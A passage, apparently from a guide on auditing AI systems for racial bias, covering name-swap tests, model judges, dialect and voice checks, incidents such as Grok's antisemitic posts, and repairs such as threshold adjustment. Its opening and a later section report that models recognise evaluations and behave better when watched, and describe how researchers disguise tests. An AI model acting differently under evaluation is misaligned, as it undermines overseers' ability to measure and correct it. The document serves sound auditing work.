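A model that recognises a bias test may behave better than it does in real use. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced how much their own values distorted their answers. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that making prompts look more like a test of gender bias changed the measured bias. Neither experiment concerned race.

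Vohra and Ravikiran tested for racial bias directly by showing models one application under four names. The models tied all four candidates every time. When asked later what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied four candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. The ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a preference, because a tie is a reasonable answer when candidates are identical. They also don't show how the models would choose between candidates who differ.

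The researchers therefore disguised the test. Each request contained four applications of different quality, and across many requests each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. No single request looked like an audit, and the models identified one as an audit only 2% of the time when that answer was not suggested to them. Given multiple-choice options, they picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests in which all the names came from one group, because the options had suggested the answer. Checkers should use an open question in a separate session to find out whether a model recognised a test.

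Even the disguised requests showed no significant racial gap, so recognition is less likely to explain the null results in hiring, at least for those five models. However, *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, found larger disparities under disguised prompts than its pooled score suggests. Recognition could also explain why Karvonen and Marks found gaps only in realistic settings, although the added details may have changed the decisions for other reasons.

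The sensible precaution is to run both plain and disguised versions and report them separately. The checker can also plant a known gap in the results to test whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50, but could not reliably distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero.

### What a name test can miss

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that names hint at class, region and immigration as well as race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) took its names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and looked up the education of mothers who choose them. Of the 18 White names, 11 were in the highest band for mothers' education and none in the lowest. Of 14 Black names, none were in the highest band and 2 were in the lowest. A system that responds to class could therefore appear to respond to race. This is a realistic worry in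 medicine, where Omar and colleagues found that models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled as having a high income.

There is good evidence that class is not the main reason human employers respond differently to different names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analysed a field experiment with 76 first names and found that race and sex explained nearly all the variation in how often employers responded. Names within the same race and sex group did about equally well, which would be surprising if employers were reacting mainly to class. We can't assume that this finding also holds for language models.

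A checker can choose Black and White names with similar class associations, but this weakens the racial signal, because the names that highly educated Black mothers commonly give their children are less recognisably Black. The distinction between race and class may matter little to applicants. If a system marks down names that sound poor, and those names are mostly Black, Black applicants are still disadvantaged.

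Another weakness is that the cases are invented. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. An AI model helped to draft six of the pain cases, and no clinician reviewed them. Real CVs and notes are longer and messier, and contain combinations of details that test designers are unlikely to think of.

A system that never uses names can also pass a name test and still treat groups differently. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the teaching applications. The impact ratios for real applicants hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race quite accurately from the remaining text. Karvonen and Marks found that models became biased when an anonymous CV mentioned a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse instead of Georgetown or Emory. So if a deployer hides names from its model,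 the checker should vary the clues that remain.

Some systems, such as the pymetrics games, have no names to swap. A matched-input test also keeps qualifications the same, so it cannot show whether a requirement is justified; Duke Power's diploma rule, for example, would have passed any test that changed only applicants' names.

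## Checking conversation and other generated content

A chatbot can explain fractions in thousands of acceptable ways, so giving different explanations to pupils called Connor and Jamal is not by itself a sign of bias. The harm may lie in a patronising tone, a missing warning, or a stereotype that looks innocent in one answer but forms a pattern over hundreds. The conversations are also private, so Jamal never sees Connor's answer, and the company may have promised that its staff won't read the chats.

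A checker has to look for at least three kinds of failure, and each needs different evidence:

| Failure | Example | What the checker has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or demeaning content about a group | A search summary warns people about being alone with members of an ethnic group | One answer |
| Stereotyped content | Black characters in a chatbot's stories are mostly athletes | Many answers to similar requests |
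| Worse help for some users | Someone who writes in dialect gets less accurate medical advice | Answers to users from different groups, and a standard of quality |

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports how the company's new voice models handled artificial prompts about hate. GPT-Live-1 scored 1.00 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.98, where higher is better, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for the models they replaced. But a model with a perfect score on these prompts could still give Black callers answers that are polite but wrong.

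### A criterion for each task

Whether an answer is worse depends on what the person needed, so each use requires its own criterion. These are examples, to be calculated separately for each racial group:

| Task | Measurable criterion |
|---|---|
| Tutoring | Of the errors a teacher marked in an essay, the share the chatbot also points out |
| Health advice | Of the cases doctors consider emergencies, the share in which the chatbot tells the user to get emergency care |
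| Customer service | Of the refund requests that meet the company's rules, the share granted in the first conversation |
| Companionship | Per 1,000 replies, the number with a racial stereotype that the user did not bring up |

The first three compare the chatbot's answer with a reference answer that a teacher, doctor or employee wrote without knowing the user's race. Companionship has no reference answer, so that check relies on raters' judgement.

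*HALF* (2025), a framework for testing the fairness of language models, gives a weight of 3 to uses where failures could cause severe harm, 2 to education and 1 to general-purpose chatbots. It gives chatbots the lowest weight on the grounds that their users usually have other sources and understand the system's limits. This is hard to defend, because people also bring homework and medical symptoms to general-purpose chatbots. Weighting by task instead of by product would avoid the problem.

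Companion chatbots are harder to check because a company may give one a race on purpose. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) used two kinds of companion. One was assigned a race and told to bring it up naturally in conversation. The other was told that it had no specified race and must not imply one, even if the user asked. The second kind gives a baseline for stereotyped replies, but the two differ both in having a race and in being told to talk about it. To separate these effects, a checker could add a third companion that has a race but no instruction to mention it.

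### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (October 2024) reports a study of what the company calls first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. Third-person fairness concerns people an institution makes decisions about, such as job applicants. The researchers kept the request the same and varied the user's name, which ChatGPT can remember from one conversation to the next. The study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models.

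To protect privacy, OpenAI used a model, GPT-4o, to analyse real transcripts and report only the trends. Answers were equally accurate whatever gender or race the user's name suggested. GPT-4o classified about 0.1% of cases overall as ones where the name led to a harmful stereotype. The rate reached about 1% in some domains on older models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst. Stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks with long answers, and "Write a story" produced more than any other prompt.

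At that rate, a million requests a day would produce about a thousand stereotyped answers. Some differences are hard to classify. For example, users with female names got more stories with female protagonists, which some of them might like.

The results for race are weaker than those for gender. On a set of public chats, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones. It also found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes. There may have been fewer, or GPT-4o may have been worse at recognising them.

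OpenAI said at the time that it had added the method to its standard evaluations. The version in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 compares only male and female names, so it doesn't test for racial bias. It uses more than 600 prompts that had drawn a lot of bias from GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o still rates the answers. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That factor may not hold for a newer model with different weaknesses. Also running the test on a random sample of current requests would show whether it does.

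### Getting hold of real conversations

Artificial prompts can miss failures that occur in real use. OpenAI notes in the GPT-Live card that real voice conversations are often longer and more ambiguous than its artificial prompts, and that failures in them can be subtler. Its test on real audio covered six kinds of content, such as self-harm and personal data, but not hate, so the near-perfect scores on hate come only from artificial prompts.

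A model is also less likely to treat an ordinary request as a test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a second model to detect reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the answer. Such reasoning was very rare in simulations of normal ChatGPT and internal coding traffic, and much more common in some artificial tests. This method detects only reasoning that appears in the model's written output, and the tests did not concern race, but the result is a good reason to prefer real requests.

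For its voice tests, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share them and removed personal details first. People who agree may differ from those who don't, so the checker should compare the two groups by language, product and type of request. A name may be the only clue to a user's race, so the checker should record each user's group, from self-report or race imputation, and store it under a random code before deleting personal details.

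Outsiders do not have the transcripts, but they can recruit users. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 American ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the partisan slant of every answer from −3 to +3.

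The same design would work for race. The difference between two identical requests shows how much answers vary by chance, and the difference between memory on and memory off shows the effect of what the chatbot knows about the user. The checker can then compare that effect between groups:

Racial difference = (memory on − memory off for Black users) − (memory on − memory off for White users)

With 80 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/80 + 1/80)). Detecting a difference half that size would take about 320 people in each group. The volunteers ask the researchers' questions, so the study cannot show whether groups get different help with the questions they would normally ask.

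### Human raters and model judges

A company with millions of conversations can't pay people to read them all, so it needs a model to judge them. The usual evidence that the model is reliable is how often it agrees with human raters, but this rate is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the raters and the model each flag 50 of the same 1,000 answers as stereotyped, but only 20 of the answers they flag are the same. They agree on 940 answers, or 94%, even though the model missed 30 of the 50 that the raters flagged.

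Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and *κ* is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.37. A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The checker should report both *κ* and the share of human-flagged answers that the judge also flagged.

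People also disagree with each other, and a majority vote can hide this. Suppose four White raters and one Black rater assess each answer. If Black people tend to find a certain phrase demeaning and White people don't notice it, that phrase will pass nearly every time. The checker should recruit several raters from each racial group, including the group that the content concerns, because raters of the same race will also disagree and one or two people can't represent a group. The checker should also keep every rating and compare the judge with each group of raters separately. A judge that agrees well with White raters but poorly with Black raters is not ready to measure anti-Black stereotypes.

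The judge may be biased too. A judge that marks down African American English, as other models have done, could rate a conversation lower because of the user's dialect. To test for this bias, a checker can write the user's message in two dialects, keep the chatbot's reply the same, and see whether the rating changes. Using judges from two companies, as the Princeton researchers did, helps reveal errors that only one makes, but both may share the same prejudice.

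Even a mediocre judge can save a lot of human work if people also check a sample of the answers it does not flag. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 answers and flags 500. People read those 500 and confirm that 200 contain a stereotype. They then read 2,000 answers chosen at random from the other 99,500 and find four more that do.

- **Missed by the judge:** 4 ÷ 2,000 × 99,500 ≈ 200 answers.
- **Estimated total:** 200 + 200 = 400, or 0.4% of all answers.

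The real rate is about twice the rate of confirmed flags. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500. The checker should repeat the estimate for each racial group, because a judge that misses more harm to one group will make that group's treatment look better than it is.

### Tracking rates by version

In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 while some of its products still used the July versions. The company tested the safety of the August versions at their lowest reasoning settings, because most use is at those settings. A log of conversations should therefore record the version, the product, the reasoning setting and the deployer's instructions.

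Changes in what people ask can look like changes in the model. If more users ask for stories in December, the stereotype rate may rise even though the chatbot is the same. Rerunning a fixed set of requests on every version separates the two. The judge that scores the answers also has to stay the same. If it changes, the new judge should rescore the old answers. The rates can then go into a control chart like any other monthly figure.

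### Dialect and accent

People may get worse service because of how they speak or write, even if the system knows nothing else about them. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports a Dalhousie University study which found that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. A deployer can check whether a chatbot gives worse help in one dialect by sending the same questions in two dialects and comparing how often the answer is correct, how often the chatbot refuses, and how often it asks the user to rephrase.

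Voice systems can also fail before the model has begun to answer. The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are poor evidence of the size of any gap today.

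Providers do not always publish the test results a deployer needs. In 2024, OpenAI referred readers to its GPT-4o system card for a comparison of voice recognition across speaker demographics. In July 2026, it launched GPT-Live as the default voice system for paying and free users. The GPT-Live card includes no results by accent, dialect or race. A deployer that wants to use such a system for a service such as a clinic's phone line has to run its own test.

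A test of a voice system should use spontaneous speech from the people who will call, because people reading a script in standard English don't use their dialect's grammar and vocabulary. Someone who knows the dialect should transcribe the speech. An automatic transcript can hide recognition errors, because the judge sees the misheard question followed by a sensible answer to it.

The word error rate also weights all words equally. If a caller says "I didn't take my tablets today" and the system transcribes it as "I did take my tablets today", only one word in six is wrong, but the meaning is reversed. The checker should also measure whether callers got what they needed.

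GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it decides during a pause whether to answer or keep listening. If its timing is based on how one group of speakers pauses, it may interrupt others more often, and word error rates would not capture this disparity. Counting interruptions per 100 turns for each group would be a simple check.

### Grok in July 2025

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. In July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, spread antisemitic tropes and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames.

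xAI traced the failure to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. With these instructions, Grok drew on existing posts on X even when they contained extremist views.

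Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions earlier, over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Musk's explanation on July 9 was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later blamed the July 7 update, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

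The posts were public, so X users and journalists could see them without special access. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot's replies on X, although people could still talk to Grok privately. The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the system around the bot and published Grok's new instructions.

xAI said the language model itself had nothing to do with the failure. If so, a bias test of the model alone would have found nothing, before or after the update. A useful test would have run the complete X bot, and would have shown it threads that already contained extremist posts.

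Sixteen hours is slow for a failure this blatant, and routine sampling could probably have caught it sooner. Suppose a judge reads 200 randomly chosen replies every hour. If 2% of replies are antisemitic, each hourly sample has a 98% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are, the chance is 18% in any one hour and about 96% over 16 hours. The real share of antisemitic replies is not public. This kind of fast check suits hostile content because one confirmed case is enough to call in a person, whereas a gap in the quality of help may take months of data to establish.

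The same fault could last much longer in a private tutoring service, because each pupil would see only a few answers and there would be no audience to object.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints are good at revealing failures that nobody thought to test for. On August 20, 2026, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, gave overtly racist answers to questions about being alone with people from certain groups. Three days later, a French comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, spotted racist bias in Google's AI summaries. By August 25, the journalist Saliou had reproduced the comedian's experiment and extended it to other chatbots, finding racist bias concerning Algerians and Roma in products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Face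 aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, 2026).

A deployer can follow up a complaint in much the same way. It should save the exact wording, model version and settings, then repeat the request many times, with other groups' names and in other languages. If a racist answer appears in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is only 23% in five runs, but 92% in 50. The deployer can then add the request to the fixed set it runs on every new version.

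Complaints are much less likely to reveal unequal help, because users rarely know what answers other people got. OpenAI acknowledged in its ChatGPT study that individual users were unlikely to notice the differences it measured. Groups may also differ in how often they complain. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 4% of its 10,000 Black users and 2% of its 50,000 White users. If one in 200 affected Black users complains and one in 50 affected White users does, the company gets 2 complaints from Black users and 20 from White users. That is 2 complaints per 10,000 Black users and 4 per 10,000 White users, even though Black users are twice as likely to get bad answers.

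Public incident databases rely heavily on news coverage and volunteer reports, so they have gaps. They are useful for finding out how similar systems have failed and for writing test cases. They can't show how often failures happen, because nobody records how many conversations went well, and one entry may stand for a single answer or for thousands. They also favour shocking content that appears in public. Grok's posts about Hitler made the news, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice to speakers of one dialect may never appear in a database.

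## Responding when a disparity is found

An alarm, a failed matched-input test or a complaint gives a deployer a reason to investigate before changing anything, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause can leave the disparity in place or make it worse. A sensible order of work is:

1. Confirm that the disparity does not come from faulty data or a change in who applied.
2. Locate the stage, site or version responsible.
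3. Judge how severe the harm is.
4. Decide whether to pause, restrict, repair or keep the system.
5. Verify the repair on new data.
6. Tell the people affected.

If the system could be doing serious and permanent harm, the deployer should restrict it at once and do the first three steps afterwards.

### From the alarm to a decision

Some alarms come from problems with the data rather than the AI system's decisions. A software update may have duplicated rows, a form may have dropped one racial category, or the deployer may have switched to newer census tables for estimating race. Someone who did not build the monitor should recalculate the rates from the raw log.

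A change in who applied takes more work to rule out. Suppose a delivery company's screening system normally selects 70% of Black applicants who have a lorry licence and 40% of those who don't. Half of Black applicants normally have the licence, so their overall selection rate is 55%. One month the rate drops to 45%, and only 30% of Black applicants have the licence. At the usual rates, the system would have selected 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. The new mix of applicants therefore explains 6 of the 10 percentage points, and the other 4 still need an explanation. The company may be responsible for the 6 points too, for example if it stopped advertising where licensed Black drivers look for work.

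To locate the cause, the deployer can measure the gap separately for each stage, site and model version. The clearest way to test an update is to run the same stored applications through the old and new versions. If the new version rejects more of the Black applicants, the update caused at least part of the gap. If the outputs match, the cause lies in the applicants, the surrounding software or the staff who act on the outputs. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the deployer needs saved outputs from it to make the comparison.

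Severity depends on how many people the disparity affects, how much each of them loses, and whether the harm can be reversed. A 15-point gap among 400 Black applicants a month means 60 of them miss out on a recommendation. That is serious, but the employer can still invite them to interview, whereas a hospital can't reverse the harm to patients who died because of a disparity in care.

| Response | When it fits |
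|---|---|
| Pause | The harm is serious or permanent, and the fallback is safer |
| Restrict | The fault affects one site, task or kind of input |
| Repair while running | The cause is known and the deployer can reverse the harm |
| Keep and monitor more closely | The gap is small, or the deployer can justify it and has found no better alternative |

Pausing a system helps only if the fallback is better. If recruiters working alone would produce a wider gap than the software, switching off the software hurts the same applicants. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator.

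Verifying a repair takes more data than finding the fault. About 270 people in each group are enough to detect a 12-point gap, but failing to detect a gap among the next 270 in each group does not show that it has closed. If the true rates are now both 60%, the deployer needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any remaining gap is below 5 points. With 100 applicants a month from each group, that takes 16 months. Running the repaired system on stored cases that weren't used to design the repair gives a faster but provisional answer. The deployer should also check other groups and measures, because a repair can shift the disparity to them.

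The deployer should tell the people affected what happened and offer them a fresh assessment, because they can't challenge a decision if they don't know anything was wrong with it. If the deployer only has estimates of race, it can reassess everyone who fell just below the cut-off in the affected period, whatever their race. This reaches the people who were harmed without sorting individuals by a guess about their race. The deployer should also warn the provider, since the same fault may affect its other customers, and keep the bad decisions out of the next model's training data.

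### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Works best when | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcome label | The model predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of medical need | Collecting the new label, and losing comparability with old results |
| New data | The model has seen too few people from one group | Time, money and privacy |
| Retraining on recent data | Conditions have changed for everyone | May leave a racial gap open, or copy past discrimination |
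| Removing an input | The input reveals race and adds little else | Other inputs may carry the same information |
| Less discriminatory alternative model | Several models perform about equally well | Needs access to training and many candidate models |
| New threshold for everyone | Errors in one group cluster just past the cut-off | More missed cases or more false alarms overall |
| Separate threshold for each group | Nobody can retrain the model, and the law allows it | May be unlawful disparate treatment |
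| Human review | Reviewers have time, and information the model lacks | Salaries, and reviewers who follow the model |

A deployer that rents its model usually can't change the labels or the training data. It can remove inputs, adjust thresholds, add reviewers or change provider. Removing inputs is easy but often does little to reduce the disparity. When researchers removed names and other clues from the Texas teaching applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. Updating a model can also leave a racial gap in place, as it did with the surgical pneumonia model.

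A less discriminatory alternative is often the best fix for a developer, because many models can perform almost equally well overall while selecting different people. The developer trains many versions with different inputs, settings and random starting points, discards those that predict too poorly for the job, and keeps the remaining one with the smallest disparity. Suppose one hiring model is right about 81.0% of applicants and has an impact ratio of 0.72, while another is right about 80.6% and has a ratio of 0.86. The employer would need a very good reason to keep the first, and if it refused to switch, it could lose a Title VII case at the third step of the disparate impact test.

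Picking the candidate model with the best measured impact ratio can make the disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose 50 candidate models all have a true impact ratio of 0.78, and each measurement has an independent random error of 0.03. The best of the 50 will appear to have a ratio of about 0.85 and pass the four-fifths rule by luck alone. The effect is usually smaller when a developer tests the models on the same applicants, because the measurements share some of their error, but the chosen model still needs a second measurement on new data.

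### Separate thresholds for each group

Changing the threshold for one group is the most direct way to close a gap in selection rates. If an employer recommends White applicants who score above 0.50 and Black applicants who score above 0.42, it fixes a disparate impact by treating individuals differently because of race, since a White applicant who scores 0.45 is turned down for a job that a Black applicant with the same score could get.

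Race-conscious corrections are clearly risky in US hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that before taking such a step, an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Choosing a fairer model before anyone applies is easier to defend, since every applicant then faces the same rule, but how far an employer may use racial data in making that choice is less settled.

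Separate thresholds don't always work, either. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source Fairlearn toolkit that adjusts a finished model's decisions by setting separate thresholds for each group. The paper's eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer lending, farm lending, healthcare, education and a set of benchmark data. For 21 combinations of data and model, Narla compared the gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups before and after the adjustment.

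The adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. The remaining three fell in between, and two of them improved. These are some of the results:

| Data and model | Groups compared | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
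| COMPAS, logistic regression | Race | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people | Race | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| Medical survey, logistic regression | Race | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Medical survey, random forest | Race | 8.9 | 25.3 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Many of the failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single decision could change the gap greatly. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 combinations with large gaps improved. Leaving them out makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't show how the seven Asian defendants were treated.

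The last exception was a random forest, a type of model that can almost memorise its training data. Narla had chosen the thresholds on that data, so they worked poorly for new people. When the thresholds were set on data not used for training, the gap in the education test fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3. A deployer who uses this repair should therefore always set the thresholds on separate data.

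The evidence that the tool harms systems that are already nearly fair is much more limited. All four combinations came from two sets of loan data, one comparing income bands and the other types of business, and the three increases ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points. The evidence for large gaps is also more limited than it looks, because Narla used one law school dataset in two evaluations. Counting it once gives 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

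The adjustment could make predictions much less accurate. On the law school data, two models lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while a third lost 1 point and closed nearly the same gap. In consumer lending, one model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment lowered the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4% overall. Only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that reported only the ratio would have called this a success. Narla notes that the tool was also optimized for a different kind of accuracy than the original models, so the fairness adjustment may not be the only cause of these problems.

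Nine of the 21 adjusted models still had gaps above 10 points, including some that had improved. So a deployer should measure the gap on groups of adequate size before adjusting a model, then check every group's actual rate as well as the ratio.

### Human review

Organisations often respond to a finding of bias by saying that a person checks every result. This safeguard works only if reviewers catch the model's biased errors more often than they accept them, and the experimental evidence is discouraging.

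In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to decide whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African American and Muslim men. When the model instead flagged a risk of violence without recommending a response, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

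In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues found much the same in hiring. Their 528 participants chose between candidates for 16 occupations, with or without a simulated AI that preferred one race. People who worked alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the group it preferred up to 90% of the time. The biased AI swayed some participants even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

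Explaining the model's reasoning may not help much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed cases to 457 clinicians, who were right 73% of the time without AI advice. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations made no significant difference. The biases tested concerned factors such as age and weight, not race.

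All three experiments used invented or simulated decisions, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may take more care. But the experiments' results are consistent enough that a deployer should not assume its reviewers will correct the model. If reviewers overturn one in ten wrongful rejections, 54 of the 60 applicants who lose a recommendation each month would still go without it.

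Human review is more likely to work if staff record their own judgement before they see the model's. The deployer can also slip in cases with known errors and compare how often reviewers catch them across racial groups.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a Justice Department case under the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. The department alleged that Meta let advertisers target housing ads by traits linked to race and other protected characteristics, and that it offered a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience partly by using those characteristics. It also alleged that Meta's delivery algorithm, which picks the people within the targeted audience who see an ad, relied on those characteristics.

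The third allegation is the interesting one for anyone who monitors AI, because an advertiser could target everyone equally and still reach a mostly White audience. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to fix this. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's (formerly Facebook) target advertising system* (2023) explains, the system addresses differences by race, ethnicity and sex between the audience an advertiser targets and the people who get the ad. For race, it works like this:

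1. Once enough people have seen an ad, Meta estimates the racial make-up of that audience with BISG and adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy.
2. It compares the result with the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting.
3. If the two differ, the system changes the ad's bid in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a user sees next.
4. It keeps measuring and adjusting for as long as the ad runs.

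The part that changes the bids does not receive any individual's estimated race, which makes the design less like setting a different rule for each racial group.

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced the agreed targets. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance, or difference between the two audiences, to at most 10% for 81.0% of the housing ads covered by the target on estimated race and 91.7% of those covered by the target on sex. The settlement also barred targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics, and Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

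The targets allow large relative gaps. Suppose Black people are 12% of an ad's eligible audience but get 2% of its showings, with the other 10 percentage points going to White people. On the usual measure of distance between two distributions, the variance is 10%, so the ad passes, although Black users got one-sixth of their proportional share. In addition, nearly one ad in five could miss the race target.

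The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department consented to, checked Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer. For the first reporting period, Guidehouse itself calculated the variance for each housing ad, separately for sex and estimated race, rather than simply accepting Meta's totals. It also used synthetic data to test how sensitive the results were to the privacy noise and the BISG cut-offs. In its first report, issued in June 2023, Guidehouse verified that the system had met the agreed standards, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). It issued another report that October.

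The system can meet its targets without giving more people a fair chance of finding a home. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They found that it reduced the variance, but that advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticise the settlement for counting showings instead of people, since ten showings to one Black user count the same as one showing to each of ten Black users.

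The settlement provided for court oversight and regular review through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, so unless the court or the parties extended the arrangement, how evenly Facebook delivers housing ads now depends on Meta's own monitoring.

### British police facial recognition

British police use retrospective facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of similar faces. In December 2025, the government published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software, *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

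The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of different software for London's Metropolitan Police. It searched for them in a database of roughly 180,000 images, balanced by ethnicity and sex. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, where any match was false. The software counts a face as a match only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold.

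| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was more than 100 times as high for Black people as for White people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, but the difference is far too big to be chance. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the problem for Black people was almost entirely among women, which a check that did not combine race with sex would have missed.

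The person at risk is someone in the database who looks like the person in the search picture, usually of the same ethnicity and sex, and who may become a suspect. Each group's risk therefore also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates when the searches were evenly balanced, but 9% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests.

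One repair is to raise the threshold for everyone, which worked in this test. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and reduced correct matches by 1.6 percentage points. Raising it to 0.90 eliminated the false matches but created a different gap, because the software then found 87% of Black, 91% of White and 98% of Asian volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and one council document said that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council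 reversed the change the following month.

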